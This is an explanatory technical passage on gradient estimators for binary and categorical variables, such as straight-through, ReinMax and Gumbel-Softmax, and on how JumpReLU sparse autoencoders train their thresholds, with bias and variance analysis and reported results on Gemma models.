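*Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov and Yanush, 2020) derives the straight-through estimator for a layer of random binary units. Each unit switches on when its input exceeds a random noise value. The exact gradient depends on how much the loss changes when one unit flips and the others stay fixed. Flipping each unit in turn gives an unbiased estimate with low variance, but requires an extra run of the network per unit. If the slope of the loss is used to approximate the change from each flip, a single backward pass computes the sum over all units. This gives the estimator from Hinton's lecture. In a single layer, the linear approximation is the only source of bias.

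The derivation also requires the stand-in function to be the probability density of the noise. Logistic noise gives the sigmoid's derivative, and uniform noise gives the clipped identity that most binary networks use. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* starts instead from a hand-picked surrogate and treats it as an approximation to the true gradient of a network with matching noise.

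Many networks have no such noise, and the estimate is then less accurate. In the one-gate example without sampling, the gate is shut when $p$ is below 0.5, and the slope of $-0.9$ pushes $p$ up. The gate is open when $p$ is above 0.5, and the slope of 1.1 pushes $p$ down. As a result, $p$ oscillates around 0.5, much like the weights that Nagel and colleagues described.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that the sampled estimator is unbiased if the loss is multilinear, meaning linear in each unit when the others are fixed. Since $b$ is either 0 or 1, $b^2 = b$, and the one-gate loss can be written in multilinear form as $0.1b + 0.2025$. With the loss in this form, the STE returns 0.1 on every sample, with no bias or variance. Every loss on binary gates has an equivalent multilinear form, but it can have up to $2^n$ terms for $n$ gates, so writing a language model's loss this way is infeasible.

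For other losses, they give a condition that guarantees the average estimate has a positive inner product with the true gradient. With units coded as $-1$ and 1, the average slope for each unit must be larger than the maximum rate at which slopes change. This condition is strict, and the one-gate example meets it only for $p$ above 0.95.

Width helps limit the bias when the loss depends on normalized sums over $n$ units, because flipping one unit then has little effect and the bound on how fast slopes change shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Shekhovtsov and Yanush claim this only for the start of training. A mask that ends training with a few decisive components has probably lost the advantage by then.

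They also traced one poor result to an earlier method that coded its units as $-1$ and 1 but left out the factor of 2 that this coding requires. A constant factor normally just changes the learning rate, but here the loss had a second term whose gradient was exact, so the missing factor changed the balance between the two terms. Training went substantially worse at all three learning rates compared.

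### Averaging the slope between 0 and 1

The finite difference that training needs is itself an average of slopes:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(x)\, dx.$$

The STE takes the slope at whichever end the sample landed on. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that this is, on average, a first-order approximation, including with more than two options. Their replacement for the STE, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both ends. They derived it from Heun's method for differential equations, but Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that it is the trapezoid rule for the integral above.

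In the one-gate example, the trapezoid rule gives $(1.1 - 0.9)/2 = 0.1$, the true gradient. The rule is exact for every quadratic loss because the slope then changes linearly, so its average is the mean of its values at 0 and 1. For other smooth losses, the error is one twelfth of the loss's third derivative at some point between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues tested 128 gates with this loss and with two variants, $|b - 0.45|^{1.5}$ and $|b - 0.45|^3$. The trapezoid rule gives 0.053 for the first variant, where the true difference is 0.106, and 0.150 for the second, where it is 0.075. Both estimates have the right sign but are off by a factor of two. On all three problems, ReinMax came close to the optimum and the plain STE did poorly.

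The bias can reverse the sign of the gradient. For example, the loss $6b^2 - 4b^3 - b$ is 0 for a shut gate and 1 for an open one, so the true gradient is 1. But the loss has slope $-1$ at both ends, so both the STE and ReinMax return $-1$ at every $p$. Simpson's rule, which adds the slope at the midpoint, would be exact here. Wang and Bui consider it impractical in general because it complicates the estimator and requires evaluating the loss at values the variable never takes.

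ReinMax uses only one sample, so it reweights the slope to include both slopes in the average. For a gate with $p = \sigma(a)$, it multiplies the slope by $(1-p)/2$ when the gate is open and by $p/2$ when it is shut, whereas the STE always uses $p(1-p)$. The rarer outcome gets the larger weight, which removes bias but adds noise. The table shows the estimates of the gradient with respect to $a$ at $p = 0.2$, where the true value is 0.016.

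| Estimator | Gate open (20%) | Gate shut (80%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | 0.176 | −0.144 | −0.080 | 0.128 |
| ReinMax | 0.440 | −0.090 | 0.016 | 0.212 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.242 | −0.041 | 0.016 | 0.113 |

ReinMax's gradient estimate is correct on average, although four in five samples have the wrong sign. REINFORCE is the least noisy of the three estimators here, but only because there is a single gate and the loss is small.

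### Gumbel-Softmax, or the Concrete relaxation

The best-known relaxation has two names because two teams found it independently in 2016. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) starts from an exact way to sample one of $k$ options with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$. For each option, the method draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. It then picks the option with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$.

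Picking the largest value is a hard choice, so the relaxation replaces it with a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

For a single gate this reduces to $s = \sigma((a + \varepsilon)/\tau)$, with $\varepsilon = \log u - \log(1-u)$. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the weight falls on one option, and at high temperatures the options share it nearly equally. Jang and colleagues began at a high temperature and lowered it during training, stopping at 0.5 in their generative models, and switched to hard choices for evaluation. (Circuit masks often use a variant, the hard concrete gate, that can reach exactly 0 or 1.)

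The relaxed objective is the average of $f(s)$, not of $f(b)$. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states that the estimator is unbiased for the relaxed objective and biased for the discrete one. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) trains masks over a network's weights and lists unbiased gradients among the relaxation's advantages over the STE. The gradients are unbiased only while the masks are soft, but the method ends by keeping a fixed number of the most probable weights.

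The one-gate example shows how different the two objectives can be. At $\tau = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the soft gate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the relaxed loss is about 0.086, less than half the lowest loss a hard gate can achieve. The relaxed loss is lowest near $p = 0.38$ at temperature 1 and near $p = 0.36$ at temperature 0.5. Below those values, its gradient has the wrong sign. The gradient has the right sign for every $p$ only if the temperature is below 0.1.

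Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018), in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions*, ran this example and found that the gradient estimate had the wrong sign over a large interval, which kept training from reaching $p = 0$. They attribute this to the soft gate, which samples slopes from across the range from 0 to 1 but draws too many from the more probable end. When $p$ is small, most of the samples come from near 0, where the slope is negative.

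They correct this by differentiating the soft gate with respect to its noise instead of its probability, which weights the slopes evenly and removes the bias for a single gate. With many gates, some bias remains because each gate's gradient still depends on soft values of the others. In an image model, the ordinary relaxation left the learned codes much less clearly 0 or 1 than the less biased methods did.

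Lowering the temperature also reduces the bias but, as usual, increases the variance. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports this tradeoff for simulations of many interacting agents.

The straight-through variant uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the soft derivative in the backward pass. As the temperature goes to zero, its average gradient estimate for one gate approaches that of the trapezoid rule, because only near-ties contribute and they fall equally on either side. The bias therefore disappears in this limit for a quadratic loss, but for $6b^2 - 4b^3 - b$ the estimate has the wrong sign at every temperature. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, sketches a proof that this variant's bias need not vanish at low temperature, and attributes this to the mismatch between the values in the forward and backward passes.

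That mismatch can still be useful. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) trains networks in which each neuron computes one of 16 logic operations, such as AND or OR. The usual method trains a weighted mixture of all 16 and then keeps only the operation with the largest weight, which can reduce accuracy by 3 per cent. Using Gumbel noise with a hard forward pass cut this discretization gap by 98 per cent and made training 4.5 times faster.

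Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise. They prove that it adds a penalty on sharp curvature to the relaxed loss, but their formula is an expansion that is accurate at high temperatures. The networks trained best at lower temperatures, between about 0.1 and 1, so the formula explains the result only loosely. A small gap is also weak evidence of a good gradient, because a hard forward pass makes the network in training resemble the finished one even if its choices are not the best available.

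### Unbiased estimators and what they cost

With many gates, a constant baseline removes only part of REINFORCE's noise, and more elaborate methods try to remove the rest.

Evaluating the loss with each gate open and then shut gives the least noise. This requires $M + 1$ runs of the network for $M$ gates, so a mask with 1,000 gates would require 1,001 runs per training step. Andriyash and colleagues cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten in an image model by usually skipping gates whose probability was near 0 or 1.

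ARM (Augment-REINFORCE-Merge) needs two runs regardless of the number of gates. It draws one random number per gate and uses it in both runs, so that a number that tends to open the gate in one run tends to shut it in the other. The difference between the two losses replaces the full loss. This works very well for one gate, but with many gates the difference mixes the effects of all of them, and ARM becomes much noisier than flipping gates one at a time. DisARM also uses two runs, but averages exactly over some of the remaining randomness.

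REBAR combines REINFORCE with a relaxation. It computes the loss of a soft gate that shares its noise with the hard one, and applies the noisy REINFORCE formula only to the difference between the hard and soft losses. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the soft loss. The combined estimate is unbiased at any temperature. Andriyash and colleagues found that the noise in the correction can grow as $1/(p(1-p))$, which is a problem for gates whose probability $p$ is near 0 or 1. RELAX adds a small neural network to the soft loss and trains it to reduce the variance further.

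REBAR needs a loss that is defined for partly open gates. Most interpretability tools have one, but *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) deals with problems where the objective is defined only for complete discrete solutions, and warns that straight-through bias is especially troublesome there.

The Gumbel-Rao estimator, from *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), first samples a discrete choice, then averages the soft derivative over many noise values that would have led to the same choice. In theory, this leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, so the estimator has lower variance than straight-through Gumbel-Softmax but the same bias. Wang and Bui report that the public implementations drop one term of the derivative, which changes the average as well.

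| Method | Runs of the loss per step | Other costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 | High variance with many gates | None |
| Flipping each gate | $M + 1$ | None | None |
| ARM, DisARM | 2 | Variance grows with the number of gates | None |
| REBAR | 2 in Andriyash and colleagues' form | Noisy near $p = 0$ or 1 | None |
| RELAX | 3 in Liu and colleagues' comparison | An extra network to train | None |
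| Gumbel-Rao | 1 | About three times slower in Wang and Bui's tests | That of straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, in theory |
| ReinMax | 1 | More variance than the STE | Trapezoid error |

### Measured bias, variance and final losses

The usual test model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. A VAE with discrete codes resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its codes are random and its loss is different. The loss is an upper bound on the information needed to describe an image, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

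Jang and colleagues compared estimators on MNIST digits, both with a VAE and on the task of predicting the lower half of a digit from its upper half. Their final losses were:

| Task and variables | REINFORCE | MuProp | STE | Gumbel-Softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-digit, on-off | 72.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Half-digit, ten options | 73.1 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
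| VAE, on-off | 112.2 | 109.7 | 116.0 | 105.0 | 111.5 |
| VAE, ten options | 110.6 | 107.0 | 110.9 | 101.5 | 107.8 |

The STE beat REINFORCE by more than ten nats on half-digits but lost to it on the VAE, narrowly in one case. The relaxation had the best result in every row, even though the evaluation used hard choices, so it produced the best discrete models in this comparison despite optimizing the wrong objective.

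To measure bias directly, Liu and colleagues used a VAE with four variables of eight options each, which gives 4,096 possible codes, few enough to compute the exact gradient by summing over them. Throughout training, ReinMax's estimates stayed closer in direction to the exact gradient than the other estimators' did. Wang and Bui measured the estimators' noise in a model of the same size. After 50 epochs, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the STE.

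Wang and Bui then built two versions of ReinMax that accept a little more bias for less variance. On the VAE with eight variables of 64 options, the better one reached a test loss of 102.8, compared with 103.4 for ReinMax and 115.5 for the STE. With 24 variables of four options, plain ReinMax still did best. The differences between the ReinMax versions are small compared with the gap between the STE and the other estimators. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) defines a general family of such estimators and solves for the member with the least variance under a limit on bias. It also reports better VAE training than with existing methods.

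Unbiased estimators have not outperformed biased ones on large problems. On a VAE with 200 on-off variables, Liu and colleagues report training losses of 97.8 for ReinMax, which is biased, 102.0 for RELAX and 100.5 for RODEO, a more recent unbiased method. RELAX and RODEO used three evaluations each. Their figures come from an earlier paper, so the tuning may not have been equal. REINFORCE and RODEO did better on simpler problems with few variables and large batches.

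*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) gives a reason for this pattern. More samples always improve an unbiased estimate but help a biased one only up to a point. With few samples, the biased estimate can be more accurate, and its advantage grows with network depth.

The plain STE is also very sensitive to its settings. With 30 variables of ten options, its final training loss was 112.6 in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 136.7 in Wang and Bui's. Both teams used the same data, layer sizes and number of epochs, so tuning is the most likely cause of the difference. In Wang and Bui's results for that configuration, all the other estimators finished within five nats of one another.

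## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders and their trained thresholds

In a sparse autoencoder, a latent fires when its input exceeds a threshold. This involves no random sampling, so the averaging that gives the threshold a gradient has to come from the data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the JumpReLU SAE around this fact. They showed that the straight-through estimator for its thresholds is a standard statistical estimate of the true gradient, with a calculable error. Their result does not extend to the rest of the encoder.

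For each latent $i$, the encoder multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and adds an offset $b_i$, which gives the pre-activation $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$. The latent's activation value $f_i$ equals $z_i$ if $z_i$ exceeds the threshold $\theta_i$, and 0 otherwise. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length 1, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$. Training minimizes the average over the data of

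$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, L_0(\mathbf{x}),$$

so $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 1.0 when its concept is present and about 0.2 when it is absent. A ReLU outputs 0.2 in the second case, which is a false positive. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes the false positive but also shrinks the correct activation to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 outputs 1.0 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Earlier SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activation values, because it has a usable gradient, but it made the shrinkage worse. The L0 penalty avoids this by penalizing every active latent by the same amount, whatever its value.

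### The gradient from borderline examples

Take an example whose pre-activation for one latent exactly equals that latent's threshold $\theta$, and let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the decoder's offset and the other latents leave unexplained. If the latent stays silent, the loss from this example includes the squared error $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$. If it fires, the squared error is $\|\mathbf{r} - \theta \mathbf{d}\|^2$, and the latent also costs $\lambda$. Silencing it therefore changes the loss by

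$$2\theta\, \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{r} - \theta^2 - \lambda.$$

The first two terms are the benefit of firing, measured in reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write this benefit as $I = 2\theta\, \mathbf{d} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$ and count a latent exactly at its threshold as half active, which makes the two expressions equal. Raising the threshold by a tiny amount $\delta$ silences a fraction $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of all examples, where $p$ is the probability density of the pre-activation. The gradient of the expected loss $F$ is therefore

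$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I \mid z = \theta\,] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta).$$

The threshold settles where the average benefit of firing on borderline examples equals the sparsity penalty for firing. For the earlier example of a single latent with inputs between 0 and 2, the formula gives the same slope as before, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - 1)$.

Hardly any examples sit exactly on the threshold, so training uses those nearby. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace two derivatives in the backward pass. Inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, the derivative of the activation value with respect to $\theta$ becomes $-\theta/\varepsilon$, and that of the on-off step in the L0 penalty becomes $-1/\varepsilon$. Outside the window, both are zero. By the chain rule, each example in the window then contributes $(I - \lambda)/\varepsilon$, and the average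 over a batch of $N$ examples is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|z - \theta| < \varepsilon/2} (I - \lambda).$$

The number of examples in the window, divided by $N\varepsilon$, is a kernel density estimate of $p(\theta)$. The kernel is the function that weights examples by their distance from $\theta$. Here it is a rectangle with bandwidth $\varepsilon$. The average of $I - \lambda$ over the examples in the window estimates the expectation in the true gradient.

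The kernel estimate of the threshold gradient is better justified than the straight-through estimator is in quantization research. It approaches the true gradient as the window narrows and the batch grows, and the argument for this mainly requires a smooth density. But the argument does not prove that training converges or that the resulting dictionary is good.

### Bias and variance of the window

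For a quantity that varies smoothly across the window, the leading bias of a rectangular kernel is $\varepsilon^2/24$ times the quantity's second derivative at the threshold. The sparsity part of the gradient, $-\lambda p(\theta)$, has this bias, and halving the window's width cuts it to a quarter.

The reconstruction part has a larger error, which follows from the estimator although Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not give it. Just below the threshold the latent is silent, so $I$ is $2\theta\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. Just above it, the latent has already explained part of the input, and $I$ drops by about $2\theta^2$. Averaging the two halves of the window gives the correct value in the middle, much as the trapezoid rule does for a quadratic loss. What remains is an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ itself:

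$$-\frac{\varepsilon\theta}{4}\,\big(p(\theta) + \theta\, p'(\theta)\big).$$

If the density is flat, this has the same effect as understating the benefit of firing by $\varepsilon\theta/4$, so thresholds end up slightly too high. In the example with inputs between 0 and 2, a window of 0.4 moves the resting point from 1 to about 1.05. The error is small when the window is much narrower than the threshold; with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\theta = 0.05$, it is half a per cent of $\theta^2$.

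The variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{p(\theta)}{N\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(I-\lambda)^2 \mid z = \theta\big],$$

so halving the window doubles the variance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and settled on 0.001, after scaling the model's activations to a mean squared length of 1. They report that this value transfers well between models and layers, but suspect that the statistical literature on choosing bandwidths could supply a more principled rule. The value depends on the scale of the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, sets both the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1.0.

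The best bandwidth for one batch is not necessarily the best for a whole training run. Noise partly averages out over many steps, but bias pushes the same way every time, so a long run favours a narrower bandwidth than a single batch.

### How few examples a rare latent gets

The expected number of examples in the window is $N\varepsilon p(\theta)$, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096. The density $p(\theta)$ is not published for individual latents, but we can estimate it roughly. If about 100 latents of similar strength and unrelated directions add up to a vector of length 1, each has a value of about 0.1. So suppose that a latent's active values are spread evenly over a range of 0.1, with the same density just below the threshold.

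A common latent that fires on 5 per cent of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) has a density of 0.5 at its threshold. On average, about two examples per batch fall in its window, and roughly one batch in eight has none. A rare latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a density of 0.0001. About one example falls in its window every 2,400 batches, or about 800 in a run of 8 billion tokens, the length Rajamanoharan and colleagues used. The true counts may be higher, because weak pre-activations from irrelevant text can cluster just below a threshold.

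The average gradient for the rare latent is still nearly correct, but almost every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero, as with the steep soft steps that Suh and colleagues describe. With these settings, the Adam optimizer's running measure of gradient sizes fades over about 1,000 steps. After a long run of zeros, Adam scales the next nonzero gradient almost entirely by that gradient's own size, so the size cancels and only the sign affects the update.

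At the learning rate that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, one isolated borderline example moves the logarithm of the threshold by about 0.002. Even 800 moves in the same direction would change the threshold only about sixfold. Isolated examples also make the threshold settle where the median benefit of borderline examples, rather than the mean, equals $\lambda$. If most of a latent's borderline examples have little or no benefit but a few have a very large one, the threshold ends up too high.

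These calculations apply only to thresholds. A rare latent's encoder and decoder weights are trained on every example on which it fires, about 80,000 in the same run. Its direction can therefore be well trained even if its threshold is not. Such a latent may represent a real concept but fire on too many or too few borderline cases. If someone used it to detect a dangerous topic, the result would be false positives or missed cases.

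### What the encoder's gradient leaves out

Changing the encoder's weights or offset can move an example across the boundary, just as changing the threshold can, and the true gradient of the expected loss includes both effects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply their pseudo-derivatives only to the threshold. In their code, the encoder receives the ordinary derivative of the activation value, which is 1 for active latents and 0 for inactive ones, and no gradient from the L0 penalty. The complete update therefore does not estimate the gradient of the stated loss.

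The paper does not derive the missing part, but its formulas are enough to do so. Raising the pre-activation of a borderline example has the opposite effect to raising the threshold, so the missing gradient for the offset is

$$-\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I \mid z = \theta\,] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta).$$

This is minus the threshold's own gradient. Once the threshold is at rest, it vanishes, and nothing is lost by leaving it out. For the weight vector, each example's effect is also multiplied by $\mathbf{x}$, because a change in $\mathbf{w}$ moves different examples by different amounts:

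$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(I - \lambda)\,\mathbf{x} \mid z = \theta\big]\, p(\theta).$$

When the threshold is at rest, $I - \lambda$ averages zero over borderline examples, and this becomes

$$-\,p(\theta)\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(I, \mathbf{x} \mid z = \theta\big),$$

the covariance between the benefit of firing and each entry of the activation vector. It need not vanish. Since $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the same for all borderline examples, the covariance has no component along $\mathbf{w}$. The missing gradient would therefore turn the encoder's direction without initially changing its length.

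A latent for dogs might have borderline examples that are half about dogs and half about wolves. Firing reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.01 more than the sparsity penalty on the dog examples, and by 0.01 less on the wolf examples. These effects cancel, so the threshold's expected gradient is zero. But if the two groups also differ along another direction, with a coordinate of 0.2 for dogs and $-0.2$ for wolves, the encoder can still improve. Turning it towards that direction would lift the dog examples over the threshold and drop the wolf examples below it, which lowers the loss. The covariance between this coordinate and the net benefit of firing is 0.002, so with a density of 0.5 the missing gradient is $-0.001$.

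Ordinary backpropagation can supply some of this push. If the latent is too active on a wolf example, the gradient of the reconstruction error lowers its value there. But this signal comes only from examples on which the latent is already active, so a dog example just below the threshold gives the encoder no signal through this latent. The signal also reflects only how strongly the latent should fire, and leaves out the sparsity penalty and the effect of switching the latent off. If the ordinary gradient and the threshold gradient both average zero while the covariance does not, training has stopped at a point where a small change in the parameters would still lower the stated loss.

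Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the missing L0 gradient is not necessarily a problem, because the threshold can control sparsity while the other parameters optimize reconstruction, as in TopK SAEs. This division is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the concern. The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is constant and drops out of the covariance, so at convergence the missing term is part of the reconstruction gradient. They do not measure how large this term is.

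One could estimate the missing term from the same window, with almost no extra computation, by giving the pre-activation a pseudo-derivative as well. A practical objection is that this estimate would be noisy, since it would rest on two examples per batch, and it would be used to update thousands of encoder weights instead of one threshold.

Many later SAEs use a different sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained some SAEs with $\lambda (L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which lets the user choose the number of active latents. As written, this penalty applies to each example separately, so an extra latent increases it more on examples that already have many active latents and reduces it on examples that have fewer than the target. The effect of an extra latent on the penalty therefore varies between examples and no longer drops out of the covariance.

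### ProLU's surrogate

ProLU, an activation function that researchers applied to SAEs earlier in 2024, has the same shape as JumpReLU, with a trained offset as the threshold. It differs in its surrogate and in using an L1-type penalty. One version replaces the step's derivative with that of a ReLU, which is 1 for every positive input, so every active example contributes to the threshold's gradient in proportion to its activation value. Examples far above the threshold contribute most, even though a small change in the threshold would not affect them, and examples just below it contribute nothing.

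For the single latent with inputs between 0 and 2, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation makes the best threshold $\lambda$. But when the latent fires, there is no reconstruction error, so the only gradient comes from the penalty, which always raises the threshold. Examples where the latent doesn't fire provide no opposing gradient. If only the threshold is trained, it rises until the latent never fires.

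A full SAE has other parameters that can counteract this push, and ProLU improved on ReLU SAEs at a given L0. This version also applies its surrogate gradient to the encoder, where it increases the ordinary gradient of active latents. In informal trials, using the surrogate for the offset alone seemed to work significantly worse, so the encoder's gradient may matter, though the surrogate and penalty both differed from JumpReLU's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their experiments because earlier work had found its reconstructions less faithful than those of Gated or TopK SAEs.

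### Anthropic's recipe

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic's interpretability team trained JumpReLU SAEs as of January 2025. The notes are informal, and they say they did not test every choice separately. The recipe keeps the rectangular window for the threshold but changes the penalty, the scale and the treatment of silent latents.

The penalty on each latent is $\lambda_S \tanh(4a)$ instead of L0, where $a$ is the activation value times the length of the latent's dictionary direction. At $a = 1$ the tanh is 0.999, so for strongly active latents the penalty is almost a count. At $a = 0.25$ it is 0.76 and still rising steeply, which gives the encoder a gradient that pushes weak activations down, whereas the L0 penalty gives it none.

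Conerly and colleagues write that, unlike Rajamanoharan and colleagues, they let the gradient flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters. In the derivatives they list, however, the window appears only in the threshold's derivative. The derivative with respect to the pre-activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. In an SAE trained with these formulas, the encoder receives a sparsity gradient, but only from active latents, and the covariance term is missing. Code that also applied the window to the pre-activation's derivative would include that term.

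Their bandwidth is 2, on data scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. For a model with $n = 4{,}096$, this corresponds to about 0.031 on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale, a window roughly 31 times wider. The batches are also eight times larger, at 32,768. Under the same density assumptions as before, the common latent gets about 500 examples per batch instead of two, and the rare one gets one every ten batches. The wider window increases the bias. The thresholds start at about 1.1, so the window initially reaches from 0.1 to 2.1, and the first-order error is about 45 per cent of $\theta^2$.

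Another term, which Conerly and colleagues call the pre-act loss, applies a small penalty whenever a latent does not fire. This pushes even latents with no examples in their window towards firing, and the team found it extremely helpful in reducing the number of dead latents, which almost never fire. However, the term deliberately changes the objective, and it slightly shifts the value at which every threshold settles.

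There is some evidence that the recipe finds sensible thresholds. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used it on synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The trained SAEs' L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. They also compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so it cannot learn a separate threshold for each latent. The two did about equally well at predicting labels from a few latents when L0 was low, and JumpReLU did much better when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the separate thresholds are the reason. They did not compare the recipe with other ways of training JumpReLU thresholds, so it is unclear which of its changes helped.

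### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on three kinds of activation after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and uses an auxiliary loss to train the first computation. They measured fidelity mainly by how much the language model's prediction error increased when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated and as well as or slightly better than TopK.

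More latents fired on over 10 per cent of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary (fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents), but because they fire so often, they account for a larger share of the activity on any given token. At a cutoff of 1 per cent, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and sometimes considerably more. Very few JumpReLU latents were dead, even without the periodic resets that the original Gated SAEs need.

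Five people judged whether individual latents had a single clear meaning. Each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs without knowing the SAE's type, for a total of 405 ratings. The three types received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per type, the margin of error on any percentage is as much as 8 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. A much larger automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. One language model prompt produced an explanation of each latent, and another used the explanation to predict the latent's activations. The predictions' average correlation with the true activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. Even an untrained SAE scored clearly above zero, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

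To test whether the rectangular kernel mattered, the team also tried triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (upside-down parabola) kernels in runs of 2 billion tokens at layer 20. The curves of fidelity against sparsity were nearly the same. That fits the theory, because another smooth weighting of the same neighbourhood changes only the size of the bias and variance. The comparison gives no evidence about the effect of the missing encoder gradient, because all of these runs lacked it. The good results against TopK do not settle that question either, since TopK's gradient also ignores the effect of examples that cross its selection boundary.

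### Thresholds under noise

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested trained thresholds under much harder conditions. They added Gaussian noise to each latent's pre-activation before the threshold, expecting this to encourage more general latents. The SAEs had 2,048 latents, took a one-layer language model's activations as input, and used the squared penalty with a target L0 of 256. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise at the start of training.

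| Noise level $\sigma$ | L0 reached (target 256) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 270 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |

L0 was about 5 per cent above the target both without noise and at low noise. At $\sigma = 0.22$ it overshot by 30 per cent, and at the two highest noise levels it fell to 203 and 122. Baker and Li attribute the fall to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the sparsity penalty can lower the thresholds to compensate. This would not explain the overshoot at 0.22.

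The results differed by at most six latents between random seeds, so they are not due to chance. At an L0 of 122, activating more latents would normally reduce both the penalty and the reconstruction error, so the thresholds seem to have stopped short of the values that minimise the objective. A biased or noisy threshold gradient is only one possible cause, because Baker and Li varied the noise but not the bandwidth. Ordinary SAEs also don't add this noise.

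TopK fixes L0 by design, but its set of active latents was less stable under noise than JumpReLU's. Baker and Li ran the same token through an SAE twice with different noise and compared the two sets of active latents. At the lowest noise level, the overlap (shared latents as a fraction of all latents in either set) was 0.71 for JumpReLU and 0.29 for TopK. With a fixed threshold, a small change affects only whether latents near the threshold are active, whereas in TopK it can reorder many closely ranked latents.

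### Which public dictionaries use trained thresholds

Some of the largest sets of SAEs that outside researchers can download use this method. Google's Gemma Scope used it in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor on 19 December 2025. It covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and is meant partly for studying jailbreaks and other safety-relevant behaviour. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its training.

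Besides SAEs, the release includes transcoders, which predict a layer component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations, crosscoders, which share latents across several layers, and cross-layer transcoders, which combine the two ideas. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, so any error in a threshold affects which latents appear in a circuit diagram.

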